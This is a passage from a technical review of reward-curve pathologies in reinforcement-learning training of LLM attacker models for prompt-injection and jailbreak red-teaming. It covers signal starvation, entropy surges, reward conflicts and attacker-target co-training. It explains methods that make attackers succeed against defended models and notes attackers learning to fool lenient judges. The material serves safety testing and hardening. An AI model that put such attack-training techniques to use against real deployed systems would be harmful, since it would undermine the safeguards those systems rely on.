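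The decisive test for mismatch is a control run that restarts from a checkpoint before the fall, keeps the same goals and settings, and generates text with arithmetic that matches the trainer's. If the fall disappears, ideally with more than one seed, mismatch was the cause. Turning on a correction takes less compute, and *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that its best combination of corrections closely tracked the matched run. But a recovery under such corrections is weaker evidence of mismatch, because they can also reduce the effects of other faults.

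None of these runs trained an attacker. Attackers are often trained with the same software, so the mismatch can occur there too, but attackers tend to write much shorter outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues capped attacks at 512 tokens, while the Alibaba experiments allowed 32,768, so the mismatch is probably less dangerous for a single-turn attacker than the mathematics results suggest.

### Entropy surges in agent training

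In single-turn reasoning training, token entropy usually drops early and stays low. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, found that in agents it instead fell, surged, subsided and surged again. They used GRPO and a related method to train models to do household tasks in a text-based simulation and to buy products on a simulated shopping site.

At first the models mostly learned the required format for their actions, and entropy fell as malformed outputs became rare. After that, successful and failed attempts had very similar internal representations. Training lowers the probability of failures, and when a failure closely resembles a success, the same update also makes the success less likely. The average log-probability of a group of $G$ attempts changes in proportion to

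$$\sum_{j=1}^{G}\hat{A}_j\,c_j$$

where $\hat{A}_j$ is the advantage of attempt $j$ and $c_j$ measures how strongly its gradient overlaps with the gradients of the whole group.

In a group with two successes at +1.73 and six failures at −0.58, the sum weighted by overlap is zero if every attempt has the same overlap. If the failures have an overlap of 1.2 and the successes 1.0, the sum is about −0.69, so the group becomes less likely overall. When this keeps happening to the model's usual, valid outputs, probability spreads to other outputs and entropy rises sharply. The new attempts are more varied and interfere less with one another, so training can reinforce the successes again. This makes the attempts more alike, and the cycle repeats.

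Reward often stalls or falls during the surge in entropy. The stored outputs contain more repeated sentences and, on the shopping site, more made-up product details. These patterns can outlast the surge because training rewards rambling attempts that still succeed, which reinforces the rambling. In one run with a 1-billion-parameter model, reward fell to zero after a surge and stayed there.

To check for this cause, a team can take successful rollouts from just before a surge and recompute their probability under the next few checkpoints. If the explanation is right, they become less likely even though they earned reward. Li and colleagues measured this drop, and also found that failed attempts interfered more strongly just before a surge than after it. Adding a training objective that separates the internal representations of successes and failures raised the collapsed shopping run from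 0% to about 80% success. This fits the explanation, though the extra objective could have helped for other reasons.

It is unclear whether attackers go through these cycles. Multi-turn attackers resemble these agents, and an attacker that has settled on a single pattern produces very similar attempts, which is the condition for interference. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' single-turn runs, however, entropy normally declined, and it exploded only when they added an entropy bonus that was too strong. Such a bonus is therefore the first thing to check for when entropy surges.

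### Output length that runs away

Runaway length is better documented in attackers. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen and colleagues report that without a format rule, their prompt-injection attacker sometimes collapsed into extremely long or endless outputs. Many were highly repetitive, and some contained random tokens. The team had also removed the KL penalty, which had been slowing the attacker down, so nothing in the objective penalized a long output if the attack worked.

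The average output length and the share of outputs that hit the length limit both rise. Reward may also become erratic, because the limit can cut off the part of an output that made the attack work. If success rates have fallen only for cut-off attacks, length is the likely cause, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint with a format rule can confirm it.

Wen and colleagues required the attacker to enclose its attack in special markers, and gave a reward of 1 only if the attack succeeded and the format was correct. An endless output never closes the markers, so it gets no reward. In their comparison, this rule kept output length under control.

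They also tried a separate bonus for correct format, but the attacker learned the format and neglected the attack, even when the bonus was small. The way GRPO computes advantages probably explains this. Suppose all eight attacks on a goal fail, four have the right format, and the bonus is 0.05. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.025, so the four correctly formatted attacks get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. A bonus of 0.5 would give the same advantages. Against a strong target, where most groups contain no success, the attacker therefore learns almost nothing except format.

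### When reward components drown each other out or conflict

The opposite can happen in groups that do contain successes. GRPO usually sums the reward components and then normalises the total, so a component's influence on a group depends on how much it varies within that group. A score that varies little has almost no effect next to one that jumps between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reward is 1.0 times attack success plus 0.5 times a score for faithfulness to the goal. Four attacks cover every combination of outcome (success or failure) and faithfulness score (0.7 or 0.8).

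| Success | Faithfulness | Advantage if rewards are added first | Advantage if each is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | +1.05 | +1.34 |
| 1 | 0.7 | +0.95 | +0.45 |
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| 0 | 0.7 | −1.05 | −1.34 |

When the rewards are added first, the more faithful of two successful attacks gains only 0.10 in advantage. This gives the attacker only a weak training signal to stay on the goal, so faithfulness can drift while total reward rises.

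The last column follows *GDPO* (2026), which stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. For each component $c$, it subtracts the group's mean $\mu_c$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_c$. It then adds the results and normalises once more, this time over the whole batch. With weights $w_c$, as Bullwinkel and colleagues use it, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i=\operatorname{normalise}_{\text{batch}}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\frac{r_{c,i}-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}\Big)$$

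In the example, faithfulness is now worth 0.89 in advantage. (The table assumes that every group in the batch looks like this one.)

Adding the rewards before normalising them also loses information. A successful attack on the wrong goal and a failed attack on the right one can have the same total reward, and GRPO then treats them as equally good. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover GDPO, calls this reward collapse. On a tool-calling task, *GDPO* reports that normalising each reward separately improved correctness and format.

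A drawback of separate normalisation is that it makes a chance difference of 0.01 in the judge's faithfulness scores count as much as a real difference. A team that switches to GDPO should check that each component's variation within a group reflects more than scoring noise, for example by scoring the same attacks twice.

You can check whether the other rewards are outweighing a component by using stored rollouts to calculate its within-group correlation with the final advantage. In the table, this correlation for faithfulness is 0.05 when the rewards are added before normalisation and 0.45 when each is normalised before they are added. A correlation near zero means the component has almost no influence on training, whatever its weight in the configuration file.

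Two reward components can also conflict. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) had this problem, or a similar one, when they added a reward for variety while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 attacker. The added reward favoured attacks that differed from a reference set the same model had written before training.

The variety reward helped in a configuration that used Qwen3-8B as both target and judge for one pass through the data. The attacker did slightly worse on the kinds of goals it had trained on, but it did better on new kinds and produced more varied successful attacks. In a second configuration, which used Gemma-3-12b-it in both roles for three passes, training collapsed and success on the training goals became extremely low. That configuration had been the best of those trained without the variety reward. Each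 result comes from a single run, so any of the differences between the configurations, or chance, could explain the collapse. Padmakumar and colleagues call it inexplicable and suggest that better settings might avoid it.

The size of the success reward may matter too. The paper's main text gives the best setting as 1.0 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, but the appendix on variety gives 0.2 for a success. With equal weights and a success reward of 0.2, a failed attack that is 0.25 less similar to the reference set than a successful one earns a higher total reward. This would be far less likely with a success reward of 1.0.

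When reward components conflict, the log shows one rising while another falls, and the total may barely change. A negative correlation between the components within groups also suggests a conflict. Restarting from a checkpoint before the fall, with the suspect term switched off, can confirm it. This test needs several seeds, because one run that avoids the collapse is not enough evidence when the original collapse was also a single run.

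### Why co-training oscillates

The target is fixed in all the cases so far, but in co-training it also learns, so an erratic attacker curve can be healthy. The attacker finds something that works, the target learns to resist it, the attacker's reward falls, and the attacker has to find something else. A reward of 0.4 at step 400 may therefore reflect a much stronger attacker than 0.6 at step 50.

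A toy model shows why the two sides need not settle down. Let $x$ be the attacker's preference for attack A over attack B, and $y$ how much more the target guards against A than against B. The attacker does best by choosing whatever the target guards less, and the target by guarding whatever the attacker prefers. If both adjust at once with step size $\eta$,

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta\,y_k,\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+\eta\,x_k$$

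$$x_{k+1}^2+y_{k+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_k^2+y_k^2)$$

When the attacker and target update at the same time, they circle the balance point and move slightly further from it at every step. If they take turns, so that the target responds to the attacker's latest move, the circling stays bounded for small steps but never dies out. Real models have many more options and can improve at everything at once, so real runs may still converge, but oscillation alone does not indicate a fault.

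Bullwinkel and colleagues alternated between training the attacker and training the target every ten steps. Their attacker had already trained against a fixed target, so it started with high rewards while the new target performed poorly. As the target became safer, the attacker's reward fell. Both models' performance fluctuated, then settled after about 500 steps. This kind of schedule causes some rise and fall in reward every twenty steps, because each model learns only while the other is fixed. Averaging the reward over complete cycles removes that pattern.

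Training can also stall because one model dominates the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the target dominated when both models started untrained, since deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new attacks. Once nearly every attack fails, the rewards within most groups are equal and the attacker has almost nothing to learn from. The target stops learning too, because its safety reward is close to the maximum in every rollout. A stronger attacker might still break that target easily, even though the log suggests a successful defence, with low attacker reward, high target safety and many groups with equal rewards.

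A target can also win by refusing everything. To prevent that, half the goals in each of the target's batches were harmless requests, and the target earned reward for answering them well.

Regularly saving both models and playing old and new versions against each other lets researchers distinguish progress from cycling or a one-sided win. If the latest attacker beats earlier targets more often than earlier attackers did, it has improved even though its training curve is flat. If it beats the current target but no longer beats older ones, the two models are cycling. A stalled attacker will also do no better than its earlier versions against a fixed outside target.

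### Is GRPO stable enough for co-training?

Published results seem to conflict on whether GRPO is stable when attacker and target are trained together. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues introduced AdvGame in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025). AdvGame trains the attacker and target simultaneously as separate models, each with its own objective, because they argue that the two models' aims are not exact opposites. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the AdvGame team found GRPO unstable when applied directly and switched to learning from comparisons between pairs of outputs. Self-RedTeam, another 2025 method, uses a variant of PPO to train one model that plays both sides, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In June 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that GRPO co-training was stable in every version they tried.

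They tested three parts of their method by removing them one at a time, with three seeds for each version. One version added up the rewards instead of using GDPO, another switched between attacker and target after every step instead of every ten, and a third started with an attacker that had no prior attack training. The table gives the attack success rate (%) against the finished target on four sets of test prompts, with the standard deviation across seeds after the ±. A lower rate means a safer target.

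| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
| Without GDPO | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |
| Switching every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |
| Without a pre-trained attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |

The full method has the lowest or tied-lowest average on every test, but three seeds are too few to establish much more than that. On WildJailbreak, removing GDPO raises the average by 8.6 points, with a standard error of about 9. For the untrained attacker, the difference is 10.3 points, with a standard error of about 10.

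Without GDPO or a pre-trained attacker, the WildJailbreak results vary about three times as much from seed to seed. With so few seeds, a difference that large would appear by chance roughly one time in ten, and the variation does not increase on every test. But if one seed produces a fairly safe target and the next produces a much weaker one, training is unstable in practice, even if each run's curves look smooth.

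Bullwinkel and colleagues base their claim of stability on a different measure, the target's helpfulness on harmless prompts, which held up throughout training in all versions and with all seeds. This rules out a target that learned to refuse everything or lost its general abilities. It provides very little evidence about the attacker, which plays no part in harmless conversations. An attacker that had collapsed into gibberish would not reduce the target's helpfulness, and might even make it easier to maintain, because the target could resist the attacks without becoming more cautious.

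Some indirect evidence suggests that the attackers kept working. Before co-training, the target complied with 85.9% of the WildJailbreak prompts, so even the weaker versions learned a great deal about resisting attacks, presumably much of it from the attacker. The reward curves for the main co-training run, including the attacker's, also level off, but this is a single run with one seed. The runs with three seeds stopped at 300 steps, while the main run took about 500 to settle, so they could not have shown a late collapse.

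The disagreement with AdvGame therefore remains open. AdvGame trains both sides at the same time, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues always alternated between them, even in the version that switched every step. They also used a KL penalty and a low learning rate in every version. Any of these differences could have kept GRPO steady, or the two groups may mean different things by "unstable". A steady run also doesn't guarantee the safer target. With attackers of the same size, the AdvGame target complied with 8.5% of the WildJailbreak prompts and the GRPO target with 31.7%, although the AdvGame target also refused more harmless requests.

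A better test of the attacker's stability would score checkpoints from every seed against one fixed target and record the share of readable attacks alongside the success rate. It would also run for at least the 500 steps that the main run needed.

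## Flat and unusually smooth curves: missing signal and saturation

A reward curve that is flat, or much smoother than sampling noise would make it, often means the attacker has stopped learning. In GRPO, this usually happens because every attack within most groups gets the same score, so the attacker learns nothing from those groups. It can happen early in a run, when the attacker almost never succeeds, or late, when it almost always does.

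### How often a group has no signal

Suppose that each attack on a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $G$ attacks in a group then succeed with probability $p^G$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. Only one of these can happen, so the probability of a uniform group is the sum:

$$U(p,G)=p^G+(1-p)^G$$

At a success rate of 1%, the chance that all eight attacks in a group fail is $0.99^8 \approx 0.923$, and the chance that all eight succeed, $0.01^8$, is negligible, so 92% of groups are uniform. The last column below gives the chance that all eight groups in a batch are uniform, in which case the attacker has nothing to learn from in that step.

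| Success rate | Uniform groups ($G=8$) | Steps with only uniform groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 25% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 4% |
| 99% | 92% | 53% |

This also explains why such curves look so smooth. At a 1% success rate with 64 rollouts per batch, the mean reward is exactly zero on about half the steps and either 0.016 or 0.031 on nearly all the others. The curve therefore looks flat on a plot that runs from 0 to 1.

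Because goals differ in difficulty, putting a run's average success rate into the formula gives only a minimum for the share of uniform groups. In the earlier noise calculation, that share could be anything from under 1% to 100% at an average success rate of 50%. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that $U$ is a convex function of $p$, so its average over goals is never lower than its value at the average success rate.

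They also measured the gap while training a 9-billion-parameter model on maths word problems in groups of four. The model's accuracy was about 25% at the start. The formula gives 32% uniform groups at that accuracy, but in one logged run 69% of the 800 groups were uniform (55% all wrong and 14% all right). The reward stayed between 0.25 and 0.40 throughout the 200 steps, so a curve can be flat for lack of signal even when the reward looks reasonable.

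Final accuracy averaged 82% over seven seeds with eight answers per group, compared with 28% with four. The runs also differed in batch configuration and answer length limit, so group size may not account for the whole difference.

### The advantage collapse rate

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, propose the share of uniform groups as a standard diagnostic. For a batch of $N$ groups, where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in group $j$, the advantage collapse rate is

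$$\text{ACR}=\frac{\text{number of groups with }\sigma_j<\tau}{N}$$

with $\tau$ set to a tiny number such as $10^{-6}$ to allow for rounding. This is essentially what TRL logs as `frac_reward_zero_std`, so most teams already have it.

On maths problems, the rate averaged between 28% and 45% under ordinary GRPO, depending on the model, and neither the loss nor the accuracy curve revealed it. He and colleagues then trained 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size. They compared the average rate over the first 100 steps with the final accuracy in percent:

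$$\text{final accuracy}\approx 51.4-29.6\times\text{ACR}_{100}$$

By this fit, a run that starts with 60% uniform groups ends about 12 points below one that starts with 20%. The early rate explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. Some of this is expected, because a small model on hard problems will have many uniform groups and would do badly anyway. The correlation makes the rate a useful early warning, but a team can't use it to predict how much a particular run would gain from lowering the rate.

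For attacker training, the collapse rate has two weaknesses. It doesn't distinguish groups that all fail from groups that all succeed, and in one of the maths models 25% of groups were all wrong and 15% all right. It also works properly only with yes-or-no scores. A graded judge might score eight equally ineffective attacks between 0.01 and 0.03, and if every group varied like this, the collapse rate would be zero. Because GRPO rescales the scores within each group, the attacker would then train on the judge's scoring noise. He et al. recommend the measure for yes-or-no rewards from deterministic checkers.

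### Flat near zero: when attacks almost never succeed

The clearest example from attacker training is in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. Plain GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model without special defences. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, the rate stayed near zero even after long training. The attacker's success rates before training largely explain the difference. It succeeded in 25 of 100 test cases against the open model, so by the formula at least 10% of groups were uniform. Against the defended model it succeeded in none, so nearly every group was uniform from the start.

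Training the attacker on the easy model first and then switching to GPT-4o did not solve the problem, because the attacker still received almost no reward as training continued.

An attacker can also be changing quickly while its reward curve stays near zero. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) ran plain GRPO against the same defended model and found that token entropy collapsed while reward stayed near zero. The paper's explanation is that the attacker copies the few attacks that happen to work, so its later attempts become more alike and it stops exploring before it finds a broadly effective strategy. The size of the advantages fits this explanation, because a lone success in a group of 15, the size used in the paper, gets an advantage of +3.7.

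The entropy curve therefore helps show whether a failing attacker is learning anything. If no attack succeeds and there is no KL penalty or other reward component, there is no gradient, and entropy should barely move. If entropy falls steadily while reward stays near zero, the attacker is learning something, probably from a few lucky attacks.

### Three ways of adding signal

Researchers have tried several responses to sparse reward, which differ mainly in where the extra information comes from.

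Wen and colleagues got a training signal by adding an easier target. They tested every attack on both a defended model and an undefended one, and gave partial credit for breaking just one of them. Scores can then vary within a group even if every attack in it fails against the defended model, and some of what the attacker learns on the undefended model carries over. With GPT-4o as the defended target, the success rate against it reached 98%, compared with 0% for an attacker trained only on the undefended model. Runs without partial credit learned much more slowly and produced weaker attacks. However, partial credit makes the total reward harder to interpret. If each target counts for half, a plateau at 0.5 can mean that the attacker always beats the undefended model and never beats the defended one, so the log needs a separate success rate for each target.

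*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) gets this information from a second language model. Its system, AutoInject, keeps the best attack found so far and uses the second model to estimate the probability that each new attack is more effective. That probability becomes part of the reward, so two failed attacks can get different scores. Removing the comparison lowered the success rate from 36.6% to 25.0% against the harder of two targets, but only from 97.7% to 95.1% against the easier one. This difference would be expected if the comparison mainly provides a signal when few attacks succeed.

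The comparison score is a poor measure of progress, though. It reflects a judgment about which attack looks better, so it can rise without any attack working. It can also stay flat while attacks improve, because each new best attack raises the standard for the next one.

PISmith adds no information about failed attacks. It tries to make successes more frequent by rewarding randomness more strongly when the average reward is low, but only while entropy is below a set limit, so that the attacks don't turn into gibberish. It also gives extra weight to rare successes. Yin and colleagues tested the parts separately against Meta-SecAlign-8B and averaged the success rate of single attempts over 13 sets of tasks:

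| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.05 |
| Extra weight on successes only | 0.09 |
| Adaptive exploration only | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.87 |

Upweighting successes helps very little when there are hardly any, so exploration has to come first. An adaptive entropy bonus for exploration may need careful adjustment, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found one difficult to tune in their attacker training.

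Both later teams report outperforming Wen and colleagues' method on most of their own tests. The query budgets and training data differed, and nobody has compared all three methods under neutral conditions, so they can't be ranked yet.

Discarding uniform groups and drawing new ones is less promising here. In He and colleagues' maths experiments, this resampling increased rollout computation by a factor of 1.8, and the increase would be far larger against a strong target. At a success rate of 1%, only about one in 13 groups of eight is mixed, so each useful group takes about 104 queries to the target. Yin and colleagues point out that the method would then discard almost the entire batch.

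Nie and colleagues dropped the comparison within the group and gave every success +1 and every failure −1, so that groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails also produce a gradient. Accuracy with groups of four rose from 28% to 74%, but the weakest model they tried, which almost never found a correct answer, did not improve. An attacker that almost never succeeds would likewise learn to avoid whatever it had just written, with very little indication of what to write instead.

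### How long to wait

Some flat starts end without any intervention. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker that writes out its reasoning before it writes the attack. One of its rewards scored that reasoning, and dropped to zero whenever the attacker decided in its reasoning not to do the task. This reward stayed near zero for about ten steps and then climbed quickly. After training, the attacker succeeded with a single message on 79% and 71% of the goals in two test sets, up from 0% and 0.5%. A separate score for the quality of its attack prompts probably helped it through the early steps, because that score can vary within a group even when every attack fails.

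A run of zeros limits how high the success rate $p$ is likely to be. The chance of no success in $N$ independent rollouts is $(1-p)^N$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/N$. Ten steps of 64 rollouts without a success are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.5%, or one success every three steps, so it makes sense to keep going. After 100 such steps the limit is 0.05%, or one success in about thirty steps, and waiting longer is unlikely to help. If some goals are much harder than others, the rollouts aren't independent and these limits are too low.

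### Flat near the top: a solved task, a weak target or a lenient judge

Saturated runs produce smooth curves for the same reason failing runs do. At a success rate of 95%, two thirds of groups are uniform, and most of the rest contain a single failure. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which covers models that operate phone apps, reports that groups with little spread in reward had become the norm after training, especially where the average reward was close to 1.

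A reward plateau near 1 may mean that the attacker has solved the task, that the target was too easy, or that the judge approves nearly everything. Mean reward and the share of uniform groups are the same in all three cases.

One of the targets in Wen and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was too easy. Before training, stating the malicious instruction with no attempt at persuasion worked on it 31% of the time. The attacker trained only against this model succeeded in 100% of test cases against it, 2% against GPT-4o-mini and 0% against GPT-4o. Poor transfer is weaker evidence of an easy target than the success rate before training, because it can also occur with a hard target. Untrained attacks on GPT-5-mini never worked, and their attacker for that model succeeded against it 92% of the time but against GPT-4o only 5% of the time.

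A harder target gives the attacker more room to improve. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that training against a relatively strong model produced attacks that were more effective and transferred better to other models.

Judges are harder to rule out, because many are lenient by design. Yin and colleagues told theirs to answer "yes" if a response followed the main intent of the injected instruction, even if it missed some details. That standard is reasonable for some purposes, but it will produce a higher plateau than a program like Wen and colleagues', which checks whether the agent made the right tool call with the right arguments. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge during training and a separate classifier for the final evaluation, so their reported success rates don't depend on the training judge's leniency.

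### When a smooth, fast rise comes from an easy component

When a curve climbs quickly with little noise, the whole increase may come from an easy part of the reward, even though the run can look ideal. Correct formatting is the usual example. It is easy to learn because the same format is right for every goal, and the model usually gets it right some of the time from the start, so most groups contain both good and bad examples to learn from.

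Suppose the reward is 1 for a successful attack plus 0.2 for correct format. If attack success stays at 1% while the share of well-formatted attacks rises from 20% to 100%, mean reward climbs from 0.05 to 0.21. In a batch of 64 independent rollouts, the standard error of the mean reward at the end of the climb is about 0.012. It would be about 0.05 if the reward came entirely from a 21% attack success rate. A reward curve that is much too smooth for the apparent success rate is therefore a reason to check the reward components separately.

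A second clue is that the share of uniform groups falls while only some attacks have the right format, then returns to about 92% once they all do. Reward levels off close to 0.2, the weight of the format term. A smaller weight would lower the plateau but wouldn't necessarily prevent the problem, as Wen and colleagues found when their attacker over-learned a format bonus.

### Checks that separate these cases

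The first check uses the stored rewards to count, for each reward component, the groups in which every attack got the lowest score and, separately, the groups in which every attack got the highest. If the judge gives graded scores, the check also requires scoring a sample of attacks twice. A group then counts as uniform if its spread is no larger than the difference between the two scorings.

A few short tests outside training cover most of the rest:

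1. **More attempts per goal.** Draw a few hundred attacks from the current attacker for each of several goals. This shows whether successes are rare or absent, and whether an average of 0.4 comes from moderately hard goals or from a mixture of trivial and impossible ones.
2. **The untrained attacker.** Run it, along with the bare goal, against the same target. If either already succeeds often, the target is too weak to show much about the training.
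3. **Mismatched responses.** Give the judge real responses paired with the wrong goals, plus some plain refusals. It should reject nearly all of them.
4. **New goals and a second judge.** Test the attacker on goals it has not trained on, and score the results with a stricter judge or by hand.

The mismatch test also allows a rough correction. If the judge wrongly approves a share $f$ of failed attacks and never misses a real success, a true success rate $s$ produces a measured rate of

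$$R=s+(1-s)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{R-f}{1-f}$$

If the measured success rate is 0.95, the true rate is 0.94 when the false approval rate $f$ is 0.1, but only 0.5 when $f$ is 0.9. The attacker may have learned to produce responses that this judge wrongly approves, so $f$ can be higher on its attacks than on the mismatched pairs. A low $f$ on those pairs therefore rules out a judge that approves everything, but not one that the attacker has learned to fool.

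| Reward curve | Uniform groups | Deciding evidence | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat near 0 | Nearly all failures | No success in several hundred attempts per goal | Target too hard for the current attacker |
| Flat near 0 | Mostly failures, a few mixed groups | Entropy keeps falling | Attacker copying a few lucky attacks |
| Flat in the middle | Many failures and many successes | Success rates per goal cluster near 0 and 1 | Goals either too hard or too easy |
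| Flat near 1 | Nearly all successes | Untrained attacker already does well | Weak target |
| Flat near 1 | Nearly all successes | Judge approves mismatched responses | Lenient judge |
| Flat near 1 | Nearly all successes | Untrained attacker fails, and a second judge confirms success on new goals | Task solved, though perhaps with one repeated attack |
| Fast, smooth rise | Fewer at first, then many again | Format score rises while attack success stays flat | Easy component |

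## Loss of variety behind a healthy reward curve

An attacker can reach a high success rate, pass a second judge's checks on new goals, and still write much the same attack every time. Training on success alone tends to produce this result, which doesn't show up in the reward curve or the loss.

### Why training on success favours one strategy

Suppose an attacker has two strategies for a goal. Strategy A works 60% of the time and strategy B 50%. If a share $x$ of its attacks use A, and $p$ is the overall success rate, the average advantages under GRPO are approximately

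$$\hat A_{A}\approx\frac{(1-x)(s_A-s_B)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},\qquad \hat A_{B}\approx-\frac{x\,(s_A-s_B)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two success rates. When the attacker uses both equally, A gets +0.10 and B gets −0.10. Once A makes up 90% of attacks, A gets only +0.02 but B gets −0.18. Training keeps pushing B down even though it works half the time, because GRPO compares attacks with one another. The expected reward is highest when the attacker uses nothing but A, so only a KL penalty or some other added term can stop the process earlier.

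If two attack strategies work equally well, every mixture of them earns the same average reward. A few lucky successes early in training can then shift the policy toward one strategy, and the reward does nothing to shift it back. This may be why each attacker in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* tended to converge on a single pattern, and why that pattern differed between seeds.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tracked the process over 24 updates of a 14-billion-parameter attacker rewarded only for successful attacks. In the run where the target was also trained, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks around updates 7 to 11 and in 83% to 88% in the last four updates. While that opening was spreading, attacks that used it had clearly positive advantages. Later, their average advantage was near zero and other attacks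 averaged between −0.12 and −0.18, the pattern the formula predicts.

Towards the end of that run, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. The attacker had largely abandoned attacks that still worked about half the time. A strategy's disappearance from an attacker's output is therefore no evidence that the target resists it. For this reason, a team should keep the successful attacks from the whole run as well as those from the final checkpoint.

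Tava also compared successful attacks with all attacks in 72 updates from three earlier runs. In every update, including the first, the successful attacks were more alike. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since Tava did not measure whether an update made particular attacks more probable. An attacker may also get better at a pattern by repeating it, which would make the pattern look inherently stronger than it was.

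### What a high success rate leaves out

An attacker that uses ten strategies, each succeeding 80% of the time, can have the same reward curve as an attacker that uses only one, so the curve doesn't show whether variety has been lost, or when. After eight updates in Tava's co-trained run, the attacker could break the original target on 92% of the development goals within eight attempts, and its attacks were still slightly more varied than before training. By update 24, its attacks had lost 45% of their original spread.

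In a safety test, testers can mistake one weakness for many. Wen and colleagues point out that their attacker's pattern was sometimes so general that a tester could discard the attacker model and wrap the same fixed text around any goal. A 100% success rate on 100 goals would then reflect a single weakness.

A narrow attacker can also distort comparisons between targets. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled the strategies in successful attacks on three commercial models and found that the leading strategies differed between models. On each model, the ten most common strategies accounted for only about half of all uses. If an attacker settles on one strategy, that choice alone could therefore make one model look weak and another strong.

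Narrow attacks may also make poor training material. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately used two existing attackers to harden the same 4-billion-parameter model against prompt injection. During attacker training, PISmith succeeded 68.75% of the time and Wen and colleagues' method 33.39%. After hardening, the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks broke the PISmith-trained target 47.5% of the time and the other target 27.5%. He, Wang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to repeated strategies. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of variety, because it covers only two attackers and they also differ in other ways, but it shows that the attacker with the higher success rate does not always produce the safer target.

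Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect the same problem in their co-trained target, which remained fairly vulnerable to jailbreaks that differed from those their attacker generated. They used the target checkpoint from when the attack reward levelled off, because further training risked fitting the target to a narrow set of attacks.

### Variety in words, in meaning and in strategy

Two attacks can share few words and still work the same way, so a team needs to know whether a diversity score measures variety in wording or in method.

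| Level | Usual measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Token entropy; Self-BLEU | One strategy in many wordings |
| Meaning | Average distance between embeddings | Differences in topic or length that look like differences in strategy |
| Strategy | Labels from people or a model | Strategies absent from the list of labels |

Token entropy is calculated from the attacker's probabilities, and the other measures from samples of its attacks. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences each attack shares with the others in a sample, so a lower value means more varied wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a text's meaning. Researchers usually calculate the distance between two attacks as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, then average over all pairs.

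Token entropy is a poor measure of strategic variety. An attacker that chooses evenly among eight strategies has $\ln 8 = 2.08$ nats of entropy from that choice, or about 0.02 per token over a 100-token attack. If it lost seven of the eight strategies, its average token entropy would fall by only 0.02, and slightly more varied wording would hide the drop.

Measures of wording can also miss the loss of variety. In Tava's runs, the share of three-word sequences that differed between attacks on the same goal stayed within 4% of its starting value, while the distance between embeddings fell by nearly half in two of the three runs. The untrained attacker's texts already shared few three-word sequences, so the wording measure started close to its maximum.

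Embedding distance works better but also reflects other differences between attacks, above all the goal. Song and colleagues generated attacks for 50 goals and compared their embeddings. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, the average similarity was 0.72 for attacks with the same goal and strategy, 0.65 when only the strategy differed, and 0.35 when only the goal differed. Changing the goal lowered similarity about five times as much as changing the strategy. A team that averages distances over attacks on many goals will mostly measure the variety of its goal list. It can avoid this by comparing attacks on the same goal or by removing the part of the embedding that identifies the goal.

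Attack length also affects measured variety. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, replicated Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding of lost variety in three runs with different seeds, starting from the same 14-billion-parameter attacker model but using a different target. Tava measured variety as the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal, divided by its value before training. This ratio ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while success on the first attempt rose from almost nothing to 85%, 58% and 77%. But longer attacks tend to have closer embeddings, even in an untrained model, and attacks had roughly doubled in length in two of the runs. Comparing only attacks of similar length gave ratios of 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so length accounts for part of the loss but not all of it.

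Strategy labels come closest to what a tester wants to know. A simple summary is the effective number of strategies,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_k q_k^2}$$

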